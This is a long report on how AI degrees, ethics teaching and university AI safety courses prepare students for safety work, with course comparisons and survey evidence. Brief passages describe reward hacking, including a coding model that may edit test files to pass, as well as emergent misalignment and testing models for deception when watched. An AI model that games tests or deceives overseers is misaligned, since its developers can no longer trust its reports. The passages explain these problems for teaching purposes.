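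In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. This is risky because the reward only approximates what the developer wants. For example, a developer might reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, while a researcher keeps a second set that the model never sees. If the pass rate rises from 60 to 95 percent on the visible tests but stays at 60 percent on the hidden ones, the model has become better at passing the visible tests, perhaps even by editing the test files, but no better at programming.

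### Three European master's degrees

A master's degree has room for more of these subjects, but universities differ in which they require. The University of Amsterdam's *Study programme* describes a broad degree in AI with seven compulsory courses. In Germany, the University of Tübingen's *Machine Learning (International Master's Program)* lists only three mandatory lecture courses. The University of Cambridge's *Indicative Course Structure* lists five modules that every student takes, plus others that depend on the student's specialist track.

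| Programme | Length | Compulsory for every student | Weight of the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, MSc Artificial Intelligence | 2 years | Machine learning; deep learning; computer vision; natural language processing; information retrieval; reinforcement learning; fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency | 36 of 120 credits |
| Tübingen, MSc Machine Learning | 2 years | Deep learning; statistical machine learning; probabilistic inference and learning | 30 of 120 credits |
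| Cambridge, MPhil in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence | 11 months | Introduction to machine learning; speech recognition; ethical considerations; deep learning and structured data; probabilistic machine learning | 40 percent of the final mark |

The Amsterdam, Cambridge and Tübingen programmes all require deep learning, which most American AI majors do not. All Amsterdam students also take reinforcement learning, as do Cambridge students on four of the five tracks, while it is optional at Tübingen. Amsterdam and Cambridge each require a course on ethics or fairness, but none of the three requires one on AI safety. Amsterdam has no compulsory course in software engineering, and Cambridge offers it only as an option.

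Applicants to the University of Tübingen's machine learning degree need about 27 European credits (a full year of study is worth 60) in calculus, linear algebra and either numerical methods or probability, according to the degree's formal regulations, the *Studien- und Prüfungsordnung der Universität Tübingen für den Studiengang Machine Learning* (2026). They also need programming and algorithms. A graduate in mathematics or physics can meet these conditions, but someone who has taken only a short applied mathematics course probably can't.

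The same regulations reserve 12 credits for "Expanded Perspectives", which students can fill with graded courses from almost anywhere in the university. The marks don't count towards the final grade, so a future safety researcher could risk a low mark in law or politics. Someone who already knows she wants a governance career may be better off with a policy degree.

A thesis lets a student work on one question for a long time, with a supervisor who sees how she handles it. Tübingen students have six months, twice the length of the fellowships that several hiring managers considered too short to judge whether someone can work independently. Cambridge students start their thesis in the spring and work on it until the course ends. According to a description of the Cambridge degree in a University of Twente database, they join the department's research groups, work closely with PhD students and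 postdocs, and write up to 15,000 words.

A thesis gives less practice in choosing questions. Cambridge students select their projects from those available in their track, so an academic has usually already decided that the question is worth asking. Amsterdam students can work with a research group or on a company's problem. Someone who wants to write about deception in language models therefore needs to find out before applying whether anyone at the university would supervise it. Academics do supervise some topics close to safety. The University of Cambridge's *2020-2021 Course Highlights* lists work on interpretability, gender bias in dialogue systems and measuring a network's uncertainty.

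### Scoring an average AI major

A degree that matched the American averages would require 18.1 credits of AI courses out of 120, or about 15 percent. If one of those courses were a three-credit ethics course, ethics would make up 2.5 percent of the degree and required technical AI about 12.6 percent. AI electives would add 9.9 credits, and other computer science courses 19.3. If the electives count towards the major's 65.5 credits, about 18 would remain for mathematics, science and other major requirements. The other 54.5 credits, almost half the degree, would be for general education and courses of the student's choice.

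In the table below, 2 means that required courses teach a skill directly, 1 means that students get some practice in it, and 0 means that they could graduate without practicing it. The scores are judgments, and someone else might score several skills a point higher or lower.

| Skill | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and mathematics | 2 | About six AI courses plus mathematics, though often no full course in deep learning |
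| Software engineering in large codebases | 1 | Plenty of programming, mostly in small projects that nobody else depends on |
| Fast experimentation | 1 | Course assignments, and at some universities a capstone |
| Research taste | 0 | Teachers set most of the questions |
| Knowledge of safety problems | 0 | Most majors require no ethics course, and an ethics course may not cover safety |
| Explaining technical matters to non-experts | 1 | Essays and presentations, mainly outside the major |
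| Knowledge of how government works | 0 | Nothing in the major |

The table can help a student decide how to use free credits. A total score would be misleading, because few jobs call for all seven skills. Three courses, such as one on AI safety where the university offers it, one on government and one in which teams maintain a shared program, would take nine credits, or 7.5 percent of the degree, and raise the scores for safety, government and software. Research taste is harder to learn through courses, and a student is more likely to develop it by working for a year in a professor's research group.

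Switching to a software engineering degree would help less than it appears to. Kahani and Jaskolka surveyed 36 software engineering instructors, and fewer than a quarter said that their required courses adequately covered how to monitor and debug machine learning models. The sample was small and recruited through social media, but the gap is important for anyone who hopes to maintain a company's safety checks.

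### Auditing a degree from its catalogue

A student can do the same calculation for a real programme in an afternoon. She should start from the official catalogue or regulations for her year of entry, because the top search results are often marketing pages. She lists every required course with its credits, lists the electives separately, and assigns each course to a skill. She then divides the credits for each skill by the degree's total credits to get that skill's share of the degree.

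The University of Wisconsin-Whitewater's *Computer Science* page lists the requirements for a computer science degree with an emphasis on AI. The degree's computer science core has eight three-credit courses, or 24 credits, compared with 19.3 in an average AI major. Two of the eight, on software engineering and cloud software development, appear to teach software skills directly. Together they make up 5 percent of a 120-credit degree. A prospective student would have to read the syllabuses to find out whether students work on a large shared program or on small exercises.

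Course titles are a poor basis for an audit. In autumn 2023 the American University of Paris (2023) taught an introductory AI course built around knowledge bases, expert systems and search, with learning listed as one of several applications. A student could do well in it without learning how to train a neural network. Many AI courses still spend a lot of time on these older methods, so the 92 percent of AI majors that require general AI coursework may be requiring very different things. "Deep learning" is just as ambiguous, because a lecturer following CS2023 could cover it without any equations.

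When Kahani and Jaskolka compared programmes, they counted a topic only if the course description or syllabus named it. Students can do the same, but they will miss some topics, particularly in AI, where one instructor told Cowit and colleagues that the course needed updating every year. A recent syllabus is therefore better evidence than a catalogue entry. The assignments show whether students train models themselves, and a linear algebra prerequisite suggests that the lecturer uses the mathematics.

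Participants in the Level Up AI discussions described AI courses so full that even computer science majors couldn't count on a place, and students from other departments had almost no chance of getting one. Before counting an elective in a programme's favour, an applicant should ask current students how often it runs and whether they got in.

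## Ethics teaching in AI degrees and whether it works

An AI degree may include only one course that seems to deal with the dangers of AI, usually one on ethics. About 38 percent of American AI majors require an ethics course. These courses spend most of their time on bias, privacy and law, and much less on how advanced AI systems might escape their developers' control. Ethics teaching seems to make students more interested in ethical problems and more confident about raising them, but nobody has shown that it changes what they do once they have a job.

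### Stand-alone courses and embedded ethics

A stand-alone ethics course has its own credits, timetable and marks. At the University of New Mexico, Buechley's *Social & Ethical Issues in Computing* meets twice a week for 50 minutes, about 25 hours over a 15-week semester. It covers privacy, security, professional codes of conduct, algorithmic bias and the effects of social media. This gives an instructor time to return to a hard question several times, but the examples may have little to do with what students build in their other courses.

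Embedded ethics places short ethics units inside technical courses. Harvard University's Embedded EthiCS programme, which dates from 2017, made the format popular. Philosophers and computer scientists design each unit together, so that the ethical question arises from that week's technical material. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that by the end of 2023 Harvard had units in every major branch of undergraduate computing except the theory of computation.

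The University of Toronto has run a similar programme since 2020. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, a typical unit takes two hours of class time, with a video or quiz beforehand and a graded assignment. In one unit, which is part of a machine learning course, students first learn how recommender systems work. Companies such as Netflix and Facebook use these programs to choose what to show each user. The students then discuss whether such a program should try to give people whatever they prefer or aim for something else, such as varied content or users' well-being.

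Suppose a system has room for two videos and ranks them by the chance that a user will watch to the end. Two angry political clips score 0.9 and 0.8, and a cooking lesson scores 0.6, so the system shows the political clips. A designer who wants more variety could subtract 0.3 from any video on the same topic as one already chosen. The second clip would then drop to 0.5, and the cooking lesson would replace it. Subtracting only 0.1 would leave the clip at 0.7, still ahead of the lesson. The programming is trivial, but someone has to decide how much variety is worth and whether users should have a say in it. Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty when they choose what to reward in training.

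Dougherty, who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, wants ethics units in theory courses too. One of his suggestions uses Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no single program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs or none have the property. After proving the theorem, a lecturer could spend fifteen minutes asking which companies make claims that it rules out. A firm couldn't honestly advertise a tool that verifies the good behavior of every AI system, though a tool might still verify particular systems. Dougherty proposes this but reports no results from a class.

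### What the courses cover

Dougherty cites two counts of degrees that require ethics. In one, 33 percent of 250 computing programmes required a stand-alone ethics course. In the other, 55 percent of 100 American bachelor's degrees required some ethics, including ethics taught within other courses. The samples differed, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how common it is to teach ethics within other courses.

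The most detailed study of what American AI ethics courses teach is now rather old. Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020), in *More Than "If Time Allows"*, read the syllabi or descriptions of 31 stand-alone AI ethics courses and 20 technical AI courses that mentioned ethics, and sorted the topics by hand. Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, collected 3,395 computing syllabi from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and found AI ethics in 75 of those syllabi. A course can appear in several rows of the table below.

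| Topic | 31 American AI ethics courses (Garrett and colleagues) | 75 Indian courses with some AI ethics (Mittal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 87% | 18% |
| Automation and robots | 71% | No such category |
| Law and policy | 55% | 42% (with privacy and data governance) |
| Philosophy and moral reasoning | 45% | 24% |
| Privacy | 32% | Included under law |
| Accountability | No such category | 32% |
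| Future of AI, including superintelligence | 26% | No such category |
| Safety and robustness | No such category | 16% |
| Concerns specific to generative AI, including misaligned values | No such category | 11% |

Neither study has a separate category for alignment, catastrophic risk or evaluating what models can do. The closest American category is the future of AI, which eight of the 31 courses (26 percent) covered. That figure could overstate or understate how many courses dealt with catastrophic risk, because the category also includes the future of jobs, and some other courses discussed AI as a threat to human existence under philosophy. In India, 12 courses, or about one in 280 of the syllabi collected, covered safety and robustness, which included reliability, hostile inputs and safe reinforcement learning.

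The Indian collection included computing courses of every kind, many of which would not be expected to cover AI ethics, so a low share was inevitable. The time that the 75 courses gave to the subject is more informative. Sixty percent covered AI ethics in one session and another 20 percent in two, while only about five courses were entirely about it. The American technical courses also gave ethics little time. All but one of those that gave a date left it to the last two classes or so, and one listed it only as a discussion topic "if time allows". Even these courses were exceptions, since an earlier survey by Saltz and colleagues found that only 12 percent of technical courses at leading American departments mentioned ethics at all.

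Neither sample is representative. The American stand-alone syllabi came mainly from instructors who had volunteered them online, and the Indian ones from universities that publish theirs. Lecturers who care about ethics are probably more willing to share, which would make the subject look more common than it is. But a lecturer can also discuss ethics without listing it on the syllabus, which would make it look less common.

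General courses on the ethics of technology gave AI less attention. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a 2020 survey by Fiesler, Garrett and Beard of 202 such courses, in which AI and algorithms ranked fifth among the topics. The top four were, in order, law and policy, privacy and surveillance, philosophy, and inequality and human rights.

AI ethics teaching has changed since 2020. The American study had no separate category for generative AI, and the CS2023 guideline for computer science degrees has since made some AI ethics part of the core for every graduate. Some courses now regularly cover alignment. For example, a general AI course at the University of Texas at Austin, described in *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), spends one week on alignment and existential threats, as much as it spends on bias and fairness. One course isn't enough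 to establish a trend, and the American and Indian studies categorized topics too differently for a comparison between them to show one.

A programme can cover ethics and still leave out what students need to find a harmful flaw. Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI*, examined the public web pages of 36 American programmes on AI in health care. Ethics appeared in 29, but only eight taught how medical data are produced or what their limits are, and none of the seven master's degrees did. To show why this matters, the paper gives the example of an algorithm that guided care for millions of patients. Its designers trained it to predict health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Students who had learned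 about fairness but not about medical data might not think to check what the cost figures measured.

Giancotti and colleagues counted any public mention of privacy, fairness or regulation as ethics and didn't grade its depth. Universities also tend to emphasise such topics in their advertising, so the figure may overstate how much ethics the 29 programmes teach.

### Effects on students' interest and confidence

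Harvard first evaluated its ethics units by surveying students. In every course, more than 80 percent found the units interesting, according to *Embedded EthiCS* (2018). This helps a department decide whether to continue the units, but it doesn't measure how much students learned.

At Toronto, Horton and colleagues (2022) added a comparison group when they tested two units in an early programming course. They surveyed students' interest in ethics and their confidence in recognising, raising and discussing ethical issues. According to Somerset's *Notes on "Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses"*, the 217 students who took the units and the 624 who did not had similar scores beforehand. Afterwards, those who took the units averaged 32.4 and the comparison group averaged 28.2. The difference is about 0.6 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), which would put the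 average student from the units above roughly 73 percent of the comparison group.

That is a large effect for two short units. But the researchers didn't assign students at random, and students who have just spent several hours discussing ethics can guess which answers their teachers want. The survey also measured how capable students felt, and none of them had to spot an ethical problem unprompted.

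A 2023 study by the same group asked whether more units would help more, and its answer, as given in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, was "not necessarily". According to a summary in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), students who took several units in one semester felt no more capable than those who took one. Scores fell between semesters, and another unit brought them back to the earlier level. The Toronto group concludes that a modest number of units spread over a degree may be enough. The same pattern would appear if each unit produced only brief enthusiasm, and a survey of attitudes can't rule that out.

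*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), from Northeastern University, also reports positive results from embedded units and acknowledges that the format had spread faster than the evidence for it. An older study in engineering shows why a comparison group matters. Scores on a standard test of moral reasoning, in which people weigh considerations in a dilemma, rose no more among students who took a full-term ethics course or embedded units than in an untaught group. The scores probably rose because students had become used to the test.

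Research outside computing also gives some reason to doubt that embedding is the better format. Antes and colleagues (2009) combined studies of ethics teaching in the sciences and found that stand-alone courses had larger effects than embedded ones, and that the more rigorous studies reported smaller effects overall. Both results predate today's embedded programmes, which philosophers usually help teach, so they may not apply to Harvard or Toronto.

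Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed 464 American computing students and professionals through a paid online panel. People who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism felt more able to deal with ethical issues (standardised coefficient 0.30) and expected workplaces to be more responsive (0.27). Both associations are moderate. The association with valuing the views of marginalised groups was 0.08, small enough to be chance.

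The same people were also somewhat more likely (0.17) to agree with statements like "a large enough dataset can overcome any bias in how it was collected." This belief is false, because more records from the same skewed source are skewed in the same way, and it is dangerous for anyone who tests AI systems. Courses may encourage it by presenting fairness as a problem with a technical fix. Optimistic people may also be more likely to choose ethics courses, or to agree with survey statements of every kind. Padiyath and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether the optimism or the ethics course came first.

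### From the classroom to work

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about how they decide where to apply for jobs. Nearly all came from universities that required some ethics teaching. Pay ranked highest of six considerations, with an average rank of 2.3, and ethical concerns ranked lowest, at 5.0. Among people who had applied to a company whose conduct worried them, only 55 percent said that learning more about that conduct made them less likely to apply. Others said that somebody else would take the job anyway, that every large company did such things, or that they needed the money.

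This doesn't show that ethics teaching fails. The survey had no group without ethics teaching, and such a group might have ranked ethics lower still. Respondents were also volunteers facing a poor job market, and a student with rent to pay may understand the ethical problem and still rank ethics low. The researchers checked ethics syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents and found only one that treated students as future workers with their own choices to make. Most students therefore had little practice with the kind of decision the survey asked about.

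Respondents also underestimated how much others in their field cared. While 22 percent were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, they thought only 1 percent of the field felt the same. A class discussion could easily correct that mistake, and people may find it easier to raise a concern when they know their colleagues share it.

The 2024 Toronto study followed students into internships and research placements. Its results suggest that embedded ethics units helped some of them recognise and handle ethical issues there, though the researchers say the question needs more research. One former student, quoted by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, reported adding accessibility features that nobody had asked for. These are the students' own accounts, and the institute had an incentive to choose encouraging ones.

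None of these evaluations follows computing students into permanent jobs and compares their conduct with that of similar people who had no ethics teaching. Padiyath and colleagues asked people with industry experience whether they had noticed an ethical issue at work and acted on it. Those who had acted felt more capable, but acting may have given them that confidence. The analysis compared courses with attitudes and attitudes with action, but did not compare courses directly with action. Outside computing, *Measuring the Impact of Ethics Education in a Physics Course* describes a survey of former students in which about three-quarters said that an ethics course had made them more confident about resolving dilemmas. The survey also had no comparison with people who hadn't taken the course.

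Students may also retain only a narrow part of what they learn. *Responsible Computing*, a longitudinal study of peer-led discussions, found that over time students mainly recalled and applied the ethical issues closest to their own identities. Graduates might therefore notice when a system treats people like them unfairly but miss harm to others.

A university could run a better test without waiting years. It could randomly choose which sections of a programming course get an ethics unit. A year later, it could give all the students a project that uses data collected without consent, say nothing about the problem, and count how many raise it. If 30 of 100 students who had taken the unit raised it, compared with 28 of 100 who had not, the gain in confidence would have had no detectable effect on behavior.

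### Criticisms of ethics teaching

Supporters of embedded ethics argue that a separate course encourages students to see ethics as somebody else's subject. Students take it once, then return to courses where only working code earns marks. Teaching ethics within technical courses addresses that problem but leaves very little time for it. A Toronto student would need about twelve units to match the class hours of the New Mexico course. Petelka, Finn and colleagues (2022) added ethics to a computer security course and concluded in *Principles Matter* that a single course was not enough to teach students how to settle ethical dilemmas.

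Lecturers often object that their courses are already too full to add ethics. Dougherty points out that machine learning and software engineering courses are just as crowded and have still made room for it. He is right that a fifteen-minute discussion after a proof doesn't displace the proof, but it is too short to teach much judgment. Short discussions in technical courses and separate ethics courses serve different purposes, so a degree with only one of them leaves a gap.

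In *You Can't Sit with Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) argue that AI ethics courses take from other disciplines only what fits a computational way of thinking. As a result, they argue, students come to believe that a good engineer can handle the ethics alone, and never learn when to turn to a sociologist, a lawyer or the people a system affects. The finding by Padiyath and colleagues about faith in technical fixes fits this argument, as does the staffing of the health programmes, where only three of the 92 listed instructors came from the social sciences or humanities.

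Philosophers help design the ethics units at Harvard and Toronto. This is an improvement, but philosophy is only one discipline, and a philosopher may know no more than an engineer about how a hospital or a welfare office works. Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, propose changing who teaches computing ethics and which authors and topics students meet. Some courses are already taught outside computer science departments. These account for eight of the 24 syllabuses examined in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025), including some from law and public policy. The researchers found some of the 24 through a conference on access and equity, so the usual mix of departments is probably narrower.

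Computer scientists can also fairly reply that a course that covered only an algorithm's social setting would leave students unable to change the algorithm. Somebody has to turn a complaint about unfairness into a different label, dataset or test. In the health care example, the person who fixes the algorithm needs to know both that cost is a bad measure of illness and how to train a model on a better one.

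The most cynical criticism is that ethics teaching mainly protects reputations. Critics say the same of the ethical principles that technology companies publish, which may help to stave off regulation, and a university benefits similarly from advertising a responsible AI degree. Money from the technology world also supports some of the teaching and research. For instance, a programme backed by Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and others partly funded the 2020 study by Garrett and colleagues. But funding alone doesn't show that a course lacks substance, and the Toronto group published a finding that more of its own units might not help, which would be odd if its aim were publicity.

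A fairer test is whether a course discusses topics that its students' likely employers would rather avoid. The evidence is mixed. Abdalla and colleagues write that none of the syllabuses in the 2020 technology ethics survey covered military uses. But Garrett and colleagues, who drew partly on the same collection, found autonomous weapons among the topics of AI ethics courses, and many of the assigned news articles were critical of Facebook. Students can apply this test by looking for a session on a current dispute about a company that recruits on their campus.

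### What ethics teaching adds to the skills list

Within an AI degree, ethics courses give the most practice in explaining technical matters to non-experts. Students discuss cases, write essays and defend a position in front of people who disagree. The audience is usually other computing students, though, so a student may never have to explain an error rate to someone unfamiliar with the term.

Many courses teach some law, which helps students begin to understand government. But a student may learn what Europe's data protection law requires of a company without learning who enforces it, how the enforcers decide which complaints to pursue, or how a legislature would amend it. Someone who wants to work in governance also needs a course in public policy.

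What students learn about safety problems depends on the syllabus, but even a course that covers only bias can teach a useful method. To test a hiring model for bias, a student compares how often it wrongly rejects qualified men and qualified women, keeping the rest of the application the same. A researcher can test a language model for deception in a similar way, by comparing how often it gives false reports on the same task with and without signs that someone is watching. A student who has done the first experiment properly will find the second much easier to design than one who has only read about biased hiring models.

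Few ethics courses build technical skills, but the University of Amsterdam's compulsory course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency does. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021) describes how students learn the subject by trying to reproduce published research. They practise machine learning and experimentation by getting another team's method working and checking whether the results hold up. The course may also improve their research taste, since students who fail to reproduce an impressive result learn to examine the next one more critically.

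On the scale used earlier for an average AI major, a typical stand-alone ethics course would raise the score for knowledge of government from 0 to 1 if it included a substantial part on law and policy. The score for explaining technical matters would stay at 1, and the score for knowledge of safety problems would stay at 0 unless the course covered how advanced models fail. A two-hour embedded unit would be too short to change any score. For a future safety researcher, an ethics course's assignments matter more than its topics, and a course that requires her to test a real model is more useful than one that ends with an essay about it.

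## University courses on AI safety

A safety course is a for-credit university course whose main subject is AI safety research. Some safety courses survey the field through lectures and readings. Others also require students to run experiments on real models, which few ethics courses do. Harvard University's first safety course, in autumn 2025, included both the survey and the experiments. It is unusually well documented because the instructor, the head teaching assistant and the students all wrote about it.

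### Getting a place at Harvard

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in 13 weekly meetings of nearly three hours each. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled out an interest form and about 70 got in. He counted 69 students at the end, while the university's evaluation lists 65. Barak wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that he capped enrollment to keep discussion workable and because computing power was limited.

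Applicants had to replicate a result on emergent misalignment over the summer as a "homework zero". Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as buggy code or wrong medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmless versions of the same data have no comparable effect, so the extra training alone can't be the cause.

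A replication like this takes a student through a whole experiment on a small scale. For example, she could train one copy of a small model on bad medical advice and another on good advice, then ask both copies 200 questions about money, friendship and other unrelated subjects. If the first copy gives 40 harmful answers and the second gives two, she has reproduced the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears even when researchers train only a tiny add-on to the model, so she doesn't need much computing power. Harvard refunded applicants up to $40. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, so the applicants were working on an open research problem.

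Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) required applicants to know probability, proofs and Python, and to be able to train a basic neural network. The staff chose students based on their homework score, interest and background. About half were experienced undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students, mostly below doctoral level.

### Replications and research projects

For the midterm assignment, students recreated a result from one of five suggested papers with a small change, such as a different model or different prompts. Rinberg wanted work that was hard to do but easy to check, and staff can see fairly quickly whether a student's graph matches the published one. Requiring a change prevented students from simply having an AI agent run the original code. He warned that AI tools might eventually make even this too easy. Barak encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and expected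 more ambitious projects in return.

The final project in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) was a paper of five to ten pages and a poster, usually by a group of two to four. Students could extend a replication or attempt open-ended research. In two of the roughly 23 projects, students looked for ways to identify an AI model from its answers to a few questions. Another, listed on the course page, was about how one model can pick up a hidden trait, such as a liking for owls, by training on another model's apparently meaningless lists of numbers.

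Each group wrote a one-page proposal and met a teaching assistant to discuss it. Rinberg had collected a long list of project ideas from researchers, but only about five groups used an idea from it. Most students therefore had to find their own question and narrow it to a manageable size, which gave them practice in research taste. They had little time, since the projects began in early November and the papers were due on 3 December.

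In most weeks, a group of about four volunteers also ran a small experiment related to the lecture and presented it in 15 minutes. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak (2025) thought it especially useful for researchers to hear about failed approaches, which published papers usually leave out. The volunteers got no credit for this work, but Rinberg would give them some in future.

Computing was fairly cheap. Barak refunded about $50 per group for the midterm assignment and up to $500 for each final project. The maximum for all 23 groups would have been $12,650, and most spent much less. Staff time was scarcer. The course had one professor and four teaching assistants, or one staff member for every 14 students. Meeting each group for half an hour would take eleven and a half hours. Most groups met Rinberg, who thought this was because he was the staff member most convinced about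 AI safety.

On the scale used earlier for AI majors, this course would raise students' scores for knowledge of safety problems from 0 to 2, for fast experimentation from 1 to 2, and for research taste from 0 to 1. It would do little to improve their software engineering in large codebases. Research taste would improve only slightly because the course is short. Students reported an average of 5.5 hours of work a week outside class, or about 70 hours over 13 weeks, which is less than two weeks of a full-time job.

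### What Harvard's students thought

In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), 44 of 65 students answered at least some questions. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Students particularly liked the guest speakers and the projects. Of the 29 who rated how well the assignments developed research skills for a dissertation, 22 chose "excellent".

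Students rated the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below the department's average, and nine of 32 called it fair or unsatisfactory. Five staff were apparently too few to comment properly on two projects per group. Students also wanted to hear about the final project earlier, and some wanted more technical lectures or problem sets. One advised future students to take an ordinary technical elective if they mainly wanted technical skills. Rinberg's separate survey, answered by 21 of 69 students, produced similar comments, which he summarised with ChatGPT.

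Eighteen of 32 students said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". These students had completed an experiment over the summer to apply, and several said the course had strengthened an interest they already had. The course might have much less effect on students who took it because it fitted their timetable.

### Teaching safety while working for an AI company

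Barak also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. A reader who commented on Rinberg's account welcomed the course but worried about this connection. OpenAI has said it wants to develop AI that can improve itself, which the reader considered extremely dangerous. The reader feared that courses like this one would dismiss such concerns and focus on short-term harms that embarrass AI companies.

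The choice of speakers gives this objection some support. Of the ten guest lecturers named in the syllabus, four worked for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind. Only two came from independent research organisations. The official student evaluation includes complaints that the course treated the industry's safety work "as gospel", and that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. These complaints appear under several questions in almost the same words, so they may all come from one student. But respondents to Rinberg's survey also expressed a fairly strong desire for more time to challenge the speakers.

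In Barak's defence, he disclosed the conflict in the syllabus and told students they could raise it with him, the other staff or the university. He encouraged them to use models from several companies and wrote that he would be just as pleased if they went to work for OpenAI's competitors. He also spent a week on self-improving AI, which the reader expected such courses to neglect. In the evaluation, 27 of 29 students said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. Another reader replied that the connection was acceptable if Barak made clear that many reasonable people consider the companies' conduct highly irresponsible. This reader was more concerned that the academics who worry most about AI rarely get to teach such a course.

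Barak acknowledged that he found OpenAI speakers easier to recruit and knew its methods best, and that he wasn't sure how well he was handling the conflict. Inviting people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind makes favouritism towards OpenAI less likely, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because those companies are also racing to build more capable models. A session with someone who thinks all of them should stop would answer it better, without making the course less technical.

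The course ran again in autumn 2026. According to Barak (2026), the October guests included Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones on the economics of AI, and John Schulman on reward hacking, in which a model gets a reward without doing what its developer wanted.

### Courses at six other universities

Safety courses elsewhere cover many of the same topics, but some let students pass without running an experiment. The Stanford row below comes from Stanford (2024), the Princeton row from Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), and the Oxford row from Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025). The University of Tübingen announced its course for summer 2026. The details for Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley come from a review of syllabi by Tan and colleagues.

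| Course | Level and preparation | Coding | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, CS120 | Undergraduate; optional machine learning recap in the first week | Optional, since the project may be a literature review or policy paper | Weekly quizzes; project (a third); two peer reviews (a tenth) |
| Princeton, COS 598A | Advanced seminar | Depends on the project | Debates 35%; participation 15%; team project 50% |
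| Carnegie Mellon, 15-783 | Graduate and doctoral | Yes | Assignments and projects |
| Berkeley, Intro to AI Safety | Undergraduate, led by students | Two or three small projects | Readings, reflections and projects |
| Tübingen, AI Safety | Master's; earlier courses in deep learning, statistical machine learning or language models "helpful" | Weekly exercise class | Not yet announced; worth 6 credits |
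| Oxford, AI Safety and Alignment | Lectures for all Oxford students, labs for one doctoral programme; probability, optimisation, machine learning and Python | Labs on four afternoons | Taking part in labs; 1,500-word report |

Princeton's debates teach students to judge research before they produce any. One student presents a paper in up to eight minutes, two criticise it and two defend it. Critics who find the experiments unconvincing must say which experiment is missing. The rest of the class scores the paper before and after the debate, as conference reviewers would. For the team project, students write a short grant proposal that states a hypothesis, the data and models they will use, and how they will measure the result. The proposal was due on 7 March and the final paper on 6 May, which gave students about twice as long as Harvard's students had.

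Princeton's earlier seminar, which Elad Hazan's *Teaching* page dates to autumn 2023, relied more on talks and student presentations. It was open to undergraduates and graduate students but required a machine learning course.

Oxford's course lasted only five days. Anyone at the university could attend the morning lectures, but only students in one doctoral training centre could join the afternoon labs. There they built small simulated worlds in which an agent learns the wrong goal, practised training a model on human feedback, and tried activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. If it does, that part probably matters for the behaviour under study. The fourth lab was about policy. Students who attended only the lectures got a survey of the field, though Oxford promised to release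 the lab materials.

Tübingen's machine learning master's has no compulsory safety course, a gap that the university's AI safety course partly fills. Three instructors teach the course, which is worth six credits, or 5 percent of the degree.

Other universities grade students more on routine practice. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) based 40 percent of the grade on eight homework assignments, 25 percent on a project and 25 percent on a final quiz. This format suits students who want more practice with the basics, as some at Harvard did. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* includes an original research project with a technical report.

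Carnegie Mellon also teaches safety for robots. Its *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* covers monitoring them for failures and measuring how uncertain their predictions are.

### A course without coding in Japan

Tan and colleagues taught a seven-week course at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan in 2024. It was mainly for master's and doctoral students but was also open to exchange students. Some of the 35 students who enrolled knew very little machine learning, so the instructors left out programming labs and had students plan tests without running them. For the final project, each team chose a risk, identified whom it might harm, designed a test for it and proposed a remedy. The project's presentation and report counted for half the marks, a midterm presentation for 30 percent and attendance for 20 percent.

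Having students plan a test of a model without running it takes few resources and teaches something that governance students need too, since someone who writes testing requirements should know what a test can detect. But a plan that looks sensible can fail when someone tries it. For example, a team might plan to count how often a model refuses to answer dangerous questions, then find that it often starts with a refusal and gives the dangerous answer two paragraphs later. Students who never run the test won't discover that they have to change how they count.

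Of the 19 students who answered a survey at the end of the course, 16 were satisfied with it. Several asked for coding or short demonstrations, and some wanted fewer guest lectures. The instructors planned to add demonstrations of five to eight minutes in which they would make a model fail. One team later turned its project into a workshop paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The paper is better evidence of learning than the survey responses, but it covers only one of the seven teams.

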